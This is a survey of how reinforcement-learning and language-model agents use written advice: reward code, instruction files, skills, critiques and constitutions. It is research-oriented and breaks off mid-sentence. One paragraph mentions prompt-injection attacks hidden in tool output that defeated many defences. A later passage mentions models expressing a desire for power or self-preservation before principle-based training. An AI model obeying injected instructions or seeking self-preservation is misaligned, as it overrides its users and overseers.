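Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, remove the separate labelling function. Each transition in their machines has a formula that applies directly to the observation. If the observation gives the door's state as a number, the formula for "door is open" could be that this number equals 0. Their agents matched existing reward-machine methods and outperformed ordinary learners. The approach suits observations whose entries have known meanings, as MiniGrid's do. For a camera image, someone would have to write a formula over thousands of pixel values, a difficulty that trained classifiers and vision-language models are meant to avoid.

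## Natural-language advice for reinforcement learning agents

Someone has to write a reward machine or an RLang program, or check one that a language model wrote. Most people who know something useful about a task would rather say it in ordinary language. Designers have enabled reinforcement learning agents in games, simulators, robots and factories to use such advice in three ways. They encode a sentence as a vector that the policy receives, translate it into rules or code, or give the agent a whole document from which it learns to pick what it needs.

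### Sentences as inputs to the policy

In instruction following, the policy π(a | s, g) receives the state s and a goal g written as a sentence. An encoder turns the sentence into a vector, which the network combines with the observation. The agent receives reward only if it follows the instruction, so it gradually learns to associate the vector with the correct behaviour. Early in training it almost never succeeds, so it learns little about either the task or the words.

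Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *ACTRCE*, got around this by relabelling failed episodes. Suppose the instruction is "open the door" and the agent ends the episode holding the key. Its reward is 0, but the episode would have succeeded if the instruction had been "pick up the key". A teacher looks at the final state and supplies that sentence, and the learner stores the episode again with the new instruction and a reward of 1. The teacher also names something the agent did not do, and the learner stores another copy with that instruction and a reward of 0. An earlier method, hindsight experience replay, relabelled episodes with the state the agent had reached. A single sentence can describe many such states, since "go to the torch" covers every camera image taken in front of a torch.

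The main tests used rooms from the video game Doom and instructions such as "go to the green torch". The encoder read the instruction word by word and produced 64 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature map that the network computed from the image. Each map was multiplied by its number, so the instruction could suppress some visual features more than others. A deep Q-network then chose whether to turn or move forward. For comparison, the researchers trained the same network without relabelling, and a version that received an arbitrary code for each instruction instead of its words.

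| Form of the instruction | Relabelling | One target | Two targets | Two targets, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | No | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Sentence | Yes | 80% | 97% | 83% |
| Arbitrary code | Yes | 80% | 24% | Not possible |

The table shows success rates averaged over only two training runs. The two-target rooms had fewer objects, all in view from the start, so scores there can be higher. With one target, the codes worked as well as sentences, so the benefit came from relabelling. With two targets, there were many more instructions, and the agent had to learn each code separately, but it could reuse what it had learned about "green" and "torch" in any sentence that contained them. An agent with a pretrained sentence encoder also succeeded 66 percent of the time when the researchers replaced a word with a synonym absent from its training, such as "lantern" for "torch".

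The teacher was a program with access to the game's internal state, so these results don't directly measure human effort. Chan and colleagues found that the agent learned about as well when the teacher stopped after the first 1 percent of frames. But in a run of 10 million frames with episodes of at most 30 steps, the teacher would still have to give more than 3,000 descriptions.

In a separate grid world with coloured goals and lava, the teacher also described the agent's deaths. An agent that had walked into red lava received a reward of 1 for the instruction "reach red lava", even though that outcome was undesirable. Learning to reach lava on instruction evidently taught the agent to control where it went. With six lava tiles on the grid, agents with this teacher reached the right goal about 80 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when the teacher commented only on desirable outcomes.

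### From English to formal advice

A program can also translate a sentence into a formal rule before it reaches the learner. In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) worked on part of a simulated robot soccer game in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two opponents. They wrote English versions of 500 statements in CLang, a formal language for coaching soccer teams, and had a program learn translation rules from the pairs. Given "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", one rule turns "player 2 has the ball" into a formal condition, another turns "pass to player 10" into an action, and further rules join the two. The program translated about a third of new sentences fully correctly and got most of the others mostly right.

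The learner estimates how long the keepers will hold the ball after each action. An advice unit adds 2.0 to that value if a rule recommends the action and subtracts 2.0 if a rule advises against it. For example, if the learned values are 9.0 for holding the ball and 10.2 for passing, advice to hold raises the value of holding to 11.0, and the keeper holds. If holding turns out badly, its learned value can fall to 7.5, which makes the total 9.5, and the keeper passes again. The advice stays fixed here and the rest of the learner compensates for it, whereas Maclin and Shavlik let training weaken the advice.

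The researchers compared five runs with each piece of advice to five without any. Advice to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres consistently improved play, and two rules about when to pass also helped. A rule against passing along the edge of the field had no consistent benefit. Combining rules usually helped less than using one alone, perhaps because rules that recommended different actions cancelled each other out. The researchers wrote all these rules directly in CLang, so they never tested whether advice translated from English, with the translator's mistakes, would have improved the team's play.

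### Reward code written by a language model

Large language models translate English into code far more reliably than the 2004 program did, and researchers now often have them write the reward function. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a short description of a robot task and the part of the simulator's source code that defines the state and action variables, such as the positions of the robot's fingertips. The system then works in rounds:

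1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python, each with named parts such as a distance reward or a speed penalty.
2. PPO trains a policy on every function that runs without errors.
3. A fitness function F, which someone has supplied separately, scores each policy on the real task. For many tasks it simply checks for success.
4. A program lists how F and each part of the best reward function changed during training. GPT-4 receives this list with the function and writes 16 new versions.

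For each task, the researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, which let the system try up to 400 reward functions. They compared the results with reward functions written by the experts who had designed the tasks, and with an earlier system that could only fill in templates.

The generated functions matched or beat the experts' on 24 of 29 tasks, or 83 percent, though the abstract counts all 24 as wins. The average improvement over the experts was 52 percent. The experts had an advantage because the PPO settings had been tuned for their reward functions. The system also had one, because it selected its functions with the same measure later used to judge them, while the experts' functions went through no such search. Without the list of individual parts, the average score on the nine tasks of one benchmark fell by 28.6 percent.

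Only a small part of the knowledge here came from the description. The variables came from the source code, and F defined success. In DoorKey, F could measure whether the agent reaches the goal. The search would then discard a function like the one that led an agent to walk in circles, as long as another candidate did better. But if all 16 policies scored 0, the search could not use F to rank them.

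People can also comment on the agent's behaviour in place of the automatic list. Ma and colleagues did this with a simulated humanoid learning to run. A large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the agent trained with the comments, which ran a little slower but more steadily. In another test, starting the search from an expert's reward function helped even when that function was poor. The researchers suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them.

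Training a policy for every candidate takes a lot of computation, and several successors try to avoid it. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe two from 2025 in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. CARD improves the code using feedback on recorded behaviour, without training a new policy in every round, and PROF works from a fixed dataset. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robots moving through crowds, screens its first candidates with correlation scores and trains policies only in later stages. *R^2E* (2026) gives the language model different roles, so some attempts explore new ideas and others refine good ones.

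It is unclear whether such elaborate searches justify the computation they use. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds beat 32 first attempts, but they matched the number of reward functions rather than the amount of computation. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports that, for searches guided by language models in general, independent attempts can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens.

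### Evaluating actions with a plant's documents

Written knowledge can also change how a learner evaluates its actions. A controller in a chemical plant might output three numbers, one for each valve, and must learn by trial and error what each valve does, even though the plant's manuals often describe this already. *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) proposes having a language model read the documents once, before training, and write relation cards. Each card names an action, a measurement it affects, and the direction and delay of the effect. For example, a card might record that opening the steam valve raises the temperature after two to five minutes.

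An embedding model turns card p into a fixed vector v_p. During operation, a small network checks how strongly the measurement has recently responded to the action and gives the card a gain g_p between 0 and 2, where 1 is neutral. If a_p is the size of the proposed action on that valve, the controller represents the whole action as

f(a) = Σₚ tanh(g_p a_p) v_p.

For a_p = 0.5, the card's vector has weight 0.46 at neutral gain. The weight rises to 0.66 if recent data increase the gain to 1.6, and falls to 0.20 if they reduce it to 0.4. The critic, a network that estimates the long-term value of actions, receives f(a) instead of the valve settings. The language model never scores actions itself and is not used once training begins.

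Zong and colleagues report no experiments, so it is not yet known whether the method helps. They say it would count against the method if an ordinary controller did just as well, or if shuffled cards worked as well as correct ones. The shuffling test matters because the method requires f(a) to preserve all the information about the valve settings, so a flexible critic could treat the card vectors as arbitrary codes and learn everything from reward. Good performance alone would not show that the critic had used the manual.

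### Choosing a tip from a manual

In 2011, S. R. K. Branavan, David Silver and Regina Barzilay built an agent that played the strategy game *Civilization II* with the help of its manual. Most of the manual's sentences are irrelevant at any given moment. The agent learned from the results of simulated games which sentence applied to the current situation, without anyone marking the right sentence.

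*Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) makes this choice a separate decision. It uses Read to Fight Monsters (RTFM), a grid game in which the agent receives a short goal and a document with the information it needs to win. The document and layout change every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a solution.

The agent has two policies, a selector and an executor. The selector compares the current state with each sentence of the document and chooses one sentence. The executor receives that sentence's vector and acts on it for ten steps before the selector chooses again. PPO trains the executor on the game's reward plus the output of a reward model, a network that learns to predict the game's reward from each transition. The selector learns from the reward predicted for the executor's ten steps, plus a small bonus when the states the agent visited have vectors similar to the sentence's.

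The table gives win rates over five runs, with the spread between runs where it matters. Reader learns a model of the game and plans with it, while txt2π processes the whole document at once. The last column is for a planner with access to the real simulator.

| Game | Zhang and colleagues | Reader | txt2π, 100 million steps | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monster, simple wording | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
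| One monster, natural wording | 0.83 ± 0.21 | 0.79 ± 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| One monster, natural wording, shuffled | 0.79 ± 0.15 | 0.63 ± 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Two monsters, simple wording | 0.60 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Two monsters, natural wording | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Zhang and colleagues trained for 1 million steps, a hundredth of the number listed for txt2π in the table. With one monster, their lead over Reader is within the spread between runs. With two monsters and natural wording, the lead is clearer but small. The repeated values of 0.50 and 0.24 are close to what an agent would get by guessing between two options once or twice, so those agents may not have used the document. If so, 0.30 is only slightly better than guessing.

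It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from choosing good sentences. Performance fell sharply without the reward model, which does not involve language. Choosing a new sentence at every step did worse than keeping one for 5 to 20 steps. The researchers did not give the executor randomly chosen sentences, which would have tested whether the selector's choices mattered.

### What giving advice costs people

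Most of these experiments used programs as teachers, which, unlike people, do not get tired or annoyed. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) had 24 people aged 18 to 62 teach two agents by voice to rescue an injured person from a building with a radiation leak. One agent took orders, and the participants used only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". It followed an order at once, kept going in that direction for several steps, and did the same whenever it returned to a place where it had followed the order. A new order replaced the old one. The other agent used Policy Shaping, an established method that learns from praise, such as "that's great", and criticism after each action.

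Participants found the agent that took orders less frustrating, more intelligent and clearer in how it used what they said. They also finished training it sooner, and it earned more reward. The number of things they said did not differ significantly between the agents. Participants' frustration depended mainly on whether they felt powerless, whether they understood the agent's choices, how complicated the instructions were and whether the agent reacted immediately. The agents differed both in how they learned and in the kind of input they accepted, so the study can't separate the effects of these two differences.

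A simulated teacher in the same work gave a misleading result because it offered advice at random moments. The agent sometimes kept walking into a wall for many episodes because no correction came, whereas a person watching would have said "left" immediately. With a few well-chosen orders, the simulated agent solved the task in its first episode, and "down" and "right" were enough for the shortest route.

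*Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learns from advice and eventually works without it. The agent first learns to follow simple advice, such as a direction, by receiving reward for obeying it, then uses this ability to learn harder forms, such as "open the blue door". Next, a coach guides it through a new task. In the final step, distillation, a second policy learns to imitate the successful runs without receiving the advice.

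In simulated mazes with a program as coach, learning from advice took less than a twentieth as many pieces of feedback as learning from a detailed reward function, and about an eighth as many as learning from demonstrations. These totals include the feedback used to teach the agent to understand advice, which was offset by reduced feedback after four mazes. They also count every piece of feedback equally, whether it is an automatic reward or a carefully chosen waypoint.

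The trials with people were much smaller, with three per condition in a grid world and two per condition with a four-legged robot. Researchers from the same university coached the agents for 30 minutes by clicking on a screen. In the grid world, coaching did slightly worse on average than demonstrating the task with arrow keys. Nobody could have steered the robot by hand, but the coached robot did about as well as one that had received some 3,000 more pieces of automatic feedback. Watkins and colleagues call these results suggestive. Together with the voice study, they show that people can teach agents with directions and waypoints, but neither study had ordinary users give advice in free sentences.

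### "Be careful near the lava"

A person watching the key-and-door task might say "be careful near the lava". Another person would understand this immediately, but an agent can follow it only if "careful" and "near" correspond to something in its Markov decision process. Tayal and colleagues call the lack of such a correspondence the grounding gap. They argue that a more detailed instruction does not necessarily help, because its usefulness depends on how precisely its words map to states, actions, goals or rewards.

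The sentence has several reasonable readings in MiniGrid.

| Reading | What it would change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Never step into lava | Forbid moving forward when lava is ahead | Prevents deaths during training |
| Keep your distance | Subtract reward for each step beside lava | May change the route |
| Don't experiment there | Choose fewer random actions beside lava | Makes training safer |
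| Slow down | Nothing, because the agent has no speed | None |

Even after someone chooses an interpretation, the sentence leaves out necessary details. Suppose the person wants the agent to keep its distance from lava, an episode may last 640 steps, and the door is so close to the lava that every route includes at least four steps beside it. The shortest route includes seven such steps, but the agent can avoid three of them by taking a detour that adds four steps to the route. Under DoorKey's reward formula, each extra step reduces the reward by 0.9/640, or about 0.0014.

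The detour reduces the agent's reward by 0.0056, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for each step beside lava is above roughly 0.0019. If the penalty is above roughly 0.24, the four unavoidable steps lose the agent more than it gains by reaching the goal, and the best policy is never to go through the door. Any value in between produces the behaviour the person probably wanted, but the word "careful" doesn't determine which one to use. Potential-based shaping could not express this advice, because it leaves the best route unchanged.

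Longer advice is not necessarily easier for an agent to follow. In "Be extremely careful near the lava, because it is hot and very dangerous", the word "hot" refers to temperature, which MiniGrid does not have, and "extremely" does not specify the size of the penalty. "Do not move forward when the tile in front of you is lava" names a condition and an action that both exist in the environment, as does the RLang restriction on lava.

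How an agent handles vague advice such as "be careful near the lava" depends on the method. If the policy receives the sentence as a vector, the words affect behaviour only to the extent that training has connected them to reward. Chan and colleagues included "avoid any lava" among their goals, and their program could check whether the agent had avoided it. An agent trained on that goal might treat "be careful near the lava" as similar, but this is not guaranteed.

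A language model writing reward code would probably choose a sensible reading, but it might use a variable that the simulator doesn't have, such as `distance_to_lava`. *ERFSL* (2026) describes language models inventing necessary variables in this way and asking the user to supply them, so the user can see what is missing. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) searches jointly for reward code and code that computes new observations from the simulator's state, so it could create the missing distance itself. A badly chosen penalty is harder to notice because the code runs normally. If the search ranks candidates only by whether the agent reaches the goal, the ranking doesn't favor those that keep the penalty.

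People can translate their own wishes into words that the agent already connects to actions. In the radiation task, the shortest route passed next to the leak, took 10 steps and earned a reward of 102. Four direction words led the simulated agent along a safer route, which took 12 steps and earned 100. Those words expressed the preference for safety exactly, but only for that map, and the teacher had to work out the route.

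An agent can also connect words to the wrong thing, much as in a reasoning shortcut. Watkins and colleagues warn that an agent may not learn what "open the door" means if a door was always in front of it when it received the advice.

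## Written guidance and text feedback for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools or code over many steps, for example by reading files, editing them and running tests. It has already learned what words such as "door" mean from its training on text, so people can advise it without first building an encoder, a compiler or a set of labelled examples. A person can type "a key opens only doors of its own colour", and the agent can use the sentence at its next step. But the sentence is only input to the network. Unlike an action restriction, it does not force any behaviour, and it has no further effect once it leaves the model's context, the text that the model processes at one time.

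Tayal and colleagues sort such text by how long its effect lasts.

- *Text that defines the task* sets the goal, the available actions and what counts as success.
- *Text that corrects an attempt*, such as "step 3 has an error", changes the current answer but leaves the model as it was, unless someone saves the comment as a note.
- *Text that changes the weights* becomes training data and affects every later interaction.

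When a coding agent fixes a bug, the bug report defines the task, and an error message from a failed test can prompt a revision. If developers later train the model on its successful and failed attempts, the revisions it made in response to the error message also affect its weights.

### Project instruction files

Many software projects, including more than 60,000 public ones, keep a file of instructions for agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, adds this file to the model's context at the start of every session. The file typically describes the project's layout, test commands and style rules.

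Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They gave four coding agents 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects, each with the developers' own file, with a file generated by a language model, and with no file. Compared with no file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average and the generated files lowered it by 2 percent. Chance could explain either difference, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files increased the cost of a task by 23 percent, and the developers' files by up to 19 percent.

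The files did influence the agents' behavior. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the project, which explains the extra cost. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help them reach the relevant files sooner.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports the opposite effect on cost, with the median time per task falling from 99 to 70 seconds. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found a case that may help reconcile the two results. One project's file included a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file in context, Claude Code ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about a quarter sooner. Evidently, a warning about a slow step can save work, while an instruction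 to run more checks can add it.

Success rates hardly changed in Khatri's study either. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs without the file and 55.6 percent with it, while Codex passed 58.8 and 56.9 percent. With at most 17 tasks, however, a real difference of even 30 points would have gone undetected almost half the time. Khatri also looked at attempts that failed only a few tests. In one, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired but wrote code that retried after a failure, a poor design choice that knowing more about the project would not have prevented.

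Instruction files often also contain prohibitions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) concludes that such a file works as advice, which each agent interprets in its own way. When the file was present, one of four agents lost a third of its score on hidden tests, and the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The agents rarely attempted a forbidden action, so the study could not measure how well the file deters them. Unlike an RLang restriction, a rule in a text file leaves the forbidden action available, so the paper recommends adding a gate, which is software that blocks the action.

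### Skill documents

A skill is a folder containing instructions in a file called SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts and reference material. The agent first receives a short description of each skill and loads the full text when a task seems to need it. This usually keeps most of the guidance out of the context.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much expert-written skills improve agents' performance. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, three times with the skills and three times without. The average success rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 percent, and all 18 combinations improved. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering.

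That difference between fields may partly explain why skills helped so much more than instruction files did. Models have learned from far more ordinary Python code than text about, say, processing a particular kind of laboratory data. The researchers also widened the gap by rejecting candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the average gain overstates what a skill would add to a task picked at random.

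Skills of compact or standard length added about 20 points, while comprehensive ones added 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10.1 points, compared with 18 to 19 for tasks with fewer, perhaps because some of the guidance conflicted. These comparisons are between different tasks, so the longer documents may have helped less because their tasks were harder. Skills lowered the success rate on 13 tasks, in some cases because they prescribed a more elaborate procedure than the task required.

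Agents that wrote their own skills before starting scored 8 to 12 points lower than agents without skills. In some runs the agent never loaded the skills it had written, and in others the skills contained confidently stated mistakes. *FinSkillBench* (2026) likewise found that self-written skills usually failed to help with investment tasks when the agent had only one attempt.

Machine-written skills do much better after testing. *Skill^∞* (2026) describes a system that revises skills based on trial runs and accepts a fix only if a new run makes progress on the original failure. It scored 60.7 percent on SkillsBench, higher than the same agent with the experts' skills. *Learning by Doing* (2026) took its skills from a stronger model's verified successes, and they produced significant gains in four of eight settings on one benchmark. In both cases the skills contained information from outside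 the model that used them, either from test results or from a stronger model.

### What a model deletes from an expert's notes

People often ask a model to tidy up or shorten a skill without testing the result. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had each of six models do this thirty times in a row, looking for problems in skills written by experts and trying to improve them. Success on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty. On a set of medical calculations, accuracy fell from 89.7 to 78.7 percent, below the 81.1 percent the models achieved with no skill.

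To find out what the rewrites had lost, the researchers had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's version. They then divided the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs and list entries, and counted how many of the model's ten skills contained each item. After thirty rewrites, 84.2 percent of the items found in all ten remained, compared with 23.1 percent of those found in none.

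In the key-and-door task, a model asked for general notes would probably write "get the key before going to the door", but it might omit "a key opens only doors of its own colour". Rewriting would tend to keep the advice that the agent could have worked out for itself and drop the rule that it needed to be told.

Guo and colleagues then put lost items back into the rewritten skills, which tests whether the losses caused the decline.

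| Version of the skill | Average success on SkillsBench |
|---|---|
| Expert's original | 40.2% |
| After thirty rewrites | 25.7% |
| Lost items restored if at least one self-written skill contained them | 30.1% |
| Lost items restored if no self-written skill contained them | 34.5% |
| All lost items restored | 35.8% |

The items that the model would not have written recovered twice as much as the others. Agents did not make full use of these items even when given the intact original. When the researchers tagged them and asked the agent in an added note to follow them exactly, success rose by another 4.8 points on average, with the expert's text unchanged.

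### Stale notes and ignored memories

Written guidance can also become wrong when the software it describes changes, and an agent that loads it gets no warning. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) examined 105 software releases from 57 projects and found that every release made part of the project's skills obsolete, typically about 92 lines.

Six agents received the old skills and the official list of code changes, and had to revise only the obsolete lines. Each agent's score was F₁ = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|), where G is the set of obsolete lines and R is the set of lines the agent changed. For example, an agent that changes 100 lines, including 60 of the 92 obsolete ones, scores 120/192, or 0.625. The six agents' average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.70. Some missed whole files, while others rewrote so much that they also changed valid guidance.

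Notes about people go out of date too, often with no official list of changes. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, asks for help with a broken leg. The second message never mentions cycling, but an assistant planning next week's commute should no longer suggest the bike. The researchers wrote 400 such cases and tested systems on each with a question about whether the old fact still held, a request that wrongly assumed it did, and an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change. The best system tested, among models from early 2026 and earlier, got 55.2 percent right.

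Even a correct and current note may have no effect. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the agent had the right value in its context in 55 difficult test episodes but acted on it in only 30. Unlike a reward machine, whose transitions are fixed, a language model has no mechanism that forces a stored fact to affect its decision.

Instructions from different sources can also contradict each other, since a user's request, a project file and a web page all enter the same context as text. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in tool output. Tayal and colleagues cite one such attack that succeeded 96.7 percent of the time against GPT-4o. They also cite a 2025 study in which attacks adapted to each defence got past all eight defences tested. Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, but Tayal and colleagues describe the current defences as narrow.

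### From one bit to a critique

Knowledge trained into a model's weights does not have to be kept in its context. However, the usual training signal for language models carries very little information. A right-or-wrong label, or a preference for answer A over answer B, carries at most one bit. If one step in a model's 16-step argument is wrong, identifying it takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so a single label is not enough. If the model solves a type of puzzle only once in 1,000 attempts, the label carries about 0.011 bits on average, because the learner can predict "wrong" and almost always be correct.

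A critique such as "you assumed that Ann always tells the truth, but then her statement about Ben contradicts his" identifies the mistake and suggests how to fix it. Training methods differ in how much of this information they keep. Some give the model the whole critique, some use it only to select good answers, and some reduce it to a score for each step. Preference training keeps only which of two answers was preferred.

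Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, wanted a model to learn from critiques during training and then do well without them. For a question x₀ and an answer y with reward R(x₀, y), their objective is

J(π) = E[R(x₀, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x₀).

During training, the model gives a first answer y₀, receives a critique c₀, and gives a second answer y₁ based on x₁, which combines the question, the first answer and the critique. Simply rewarding both answers can make the model good at using critiques while hardly improving its first answers, which are normally the only ones users see. Song and colleagues propose two ways to avoid this.

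*Self-distillation* trains the model to give the corrected answer straight away. It adjusts the model's weights in the direction A · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀), which makes the second answer, y₁, more likely in response to the question x₀ alone if A is positive, and less likely if A is negative. A is the reward of y₁ minus the average reward of the *first* answers. If two of eight first answers were right, a correct second answer has A = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

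A more common choice would be to subtract the average reward of the second answers, but then the model learns nothing from a group when the critiques work so well that all eight second answers are right, because each gets 1 − 1 = 0. With a 95 percent success rate after the critique, this happens in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66 percent of groups.

The model wrote y₁ with the critique in context but has to learn to produce it without the critique. An exact correction for this mismatch would multiply each update by π(y₁ | x₀)/π(y₁ | x₁), a product of one ratio per token. If every ratio is 0.99, a 500-token answer gets a factor of about 0.007, so small differences in wording make the updates very uneven. Song and colleagues leave the correction out. This biases the updates, but training was more stable and the results were better.

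*Feedback modelling* also trains the model to predict the critique. It maximises the ordinary reward for both answers minus the prediction loss, −log π(c₀ | x₀, y₀), weighted by λ. The model can learn from every word of a critique even when all its answers are wrong. It can also critique its own answers later, although the benefit levels off after a few rounds.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. The table shows the quality of first answers after training. "Reward only" is GRPO, a standard method that compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. "Both answers rewarded" is the obvious way to use critiques. The last two rows are scores from 1 to 10, and the others are fractions correct.

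| Task | Untrained | Reward only | Both answers rewarded | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-teller puzzles | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary matrix puzzles | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
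| Story writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| Varied writing | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Critiques more than doubled the success rate on two of the three puzzles, but only with the new methods. Improvements in mathematics were much smaller. The model in the last row had trained only on stories, so its better score on other kinds of writing is some evidence that what it learned transfers.

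The content of the critiques mattered, since self-distillation did clearly worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. However, the critic was about thirty times the size of the learner, and its critiques may have supplied much of the solution. The experiments don't show how much a model would learn from ordinary users' comments, which are shorter and less consistent.

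### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

A critique can also improve the instructions that a model receives. *GEPA* (2025) introduced a method that keeps a collection of prompts and improves them in rounds. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) gives the steps:

1. Choose a prompt that is among the best on at least some examples.
2. Run the model with it on a few tasks and record what happens.
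3. Have a second language model read the records, diagnose the failures and edit the prompt.
4. Score the new prompt on a fixed set of examples, add it to the collection and discard prompts that others beat across the board.

GEPA keeps prompts that do well on different examples so that its search can combine their lessons. According to the original paper, it can outperform GRPO while using far fewer attempts. It also produces a prompt that, unlike model weights, a person can read and correct.

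Prompt rewriting did not always perform as well as training in Song and colleagues' tests. Feedback Descent, another method that changes only text, scored 0.055 on the truth-teller puzzles, no better than the untrained model. But it scored 8.25 in story writing, higher than reward-only training. A better prompt can describe what readers want, but it may not give a small model a reasoning skill it lacks.

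The lessons in a prompt can also be too specific. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) applied GEPA to an agent working in a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one round and 195 after a second, mostly with lessons about individual tasks. After the first round, success on the original tasks rose from 62.5 to 70.8 percent, but on a larger set that included new tasks, the agent scored 54.5 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for the original prompt. The researchers call this overfitting, but they develop a competing product. The percentages are also consistent with 22 tasks run twice each, in which case the gap is one successful run. The prompt's length and content are therefore better evidence of overfitting than the scores.

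Some projects combine the two approaches by improving prompts and then training the model to behave the same way without them. In *P^2O* (2026), prompts written by a stronger model scored 24.4 percent on hard development problems, while the learner's own prompts scored 16.2 percent. Yet training on the stronger model's prompts gave a worse final result than training on the learner's own. *P^2O* argues that a prompt helps in the long run only if it brings out behaviour that the learner can absorb.

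### Critics with the same blind spots

All of these methods depend on the quality of the critique, and the easiest critic to use is the model itself. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer. For example, a model that wrongly treats any key as able to open any door will plan to use the blue key on the yellow door, and will find no error when prompted to check the plan. Several copies of the model may also debate the plan without finding the error.

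Running the plan would reveal the problem, because the door would stay locked. Tests, search results and error messages give critics information that the model did not have. The model can still misread them, for instance by concluding that it was facing the wrong way. Critics trained for the job also do better than a model reviewing its own work. One example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code.

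A mistaken critique does more lasting damage when an agent stores it in memory or trains on it. A wrong lesson in memory can mislead the agent in every later episode where it retrieves that lesson. Models trained on critiques may also learn to accept them indiscriminately.

### Written principles as training data

Critiques usually concern one answer at a time, but people can also write general principles and have a model apply them. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which does this in two stages. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a principle from a written list, and revises it. Training on the revised answers teaches the model to give such answers without the principle in context, much as self-distillation does with critiques. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to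 the principles, and its choices replace human judgements of harmlessness in reinforcement learning.

The principles affect the weights only through the examples they select and shape, so anything the judging model misunderstands about a principle becomes part of the training data. In the second stage, each example again carries at most one bit of information. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model that both writes and judges answers can amplify its own biases.

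Developers have since written longer guidance and used it in more ways. In deliberative alignment, introduced in 2024, OpenAI has a model reason about the relevant safety policy while answering, then trains it on that reasoning with the policy removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall the policy. In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models, which includes reasons for its principles. The company uses it to produce training documents, conversations and rankings of answers.

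Developers hope that a model will apply a written principle to cases nobody wrote down. Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2023 with a single principle, roughly to do what is best for humanity. Large models trained with it stopped expressing a desire for power or self-preservation, which the principle doesn't mention, but more detailed principles gave better control over specific harms. The study measured what models wrote in conversation, which is weaker evidence about how an agent with tools would act on the same principle. For narrower rules, Wang and colleagues cite contrary evidence from IFBench, a 2025 benchmark on which models trained to obey a small set of checkable instructions did poorly with new ones.

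## Demonstrations and corrections interpreted through shared features

People can often show what they want more easily than they can write it down. Someone who thinks a robot arm is carrying coffee too close to a laptop can push the arm away or guide it along a better path. The push shows how the arm should have moved that time, but the robot also needs to know the reason for the push to act well when the laptop is somewhere else. Researchers therefore describe paths by features, which are measurable properties such as distance from the laptop or height above the table, and have the robot infer which features the person cared about.

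### Reward as a weighted sum of features

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, use the standard form of this inference. Let Φᵢ(τ) be the total of feature i along a path τ. The reward for the path is

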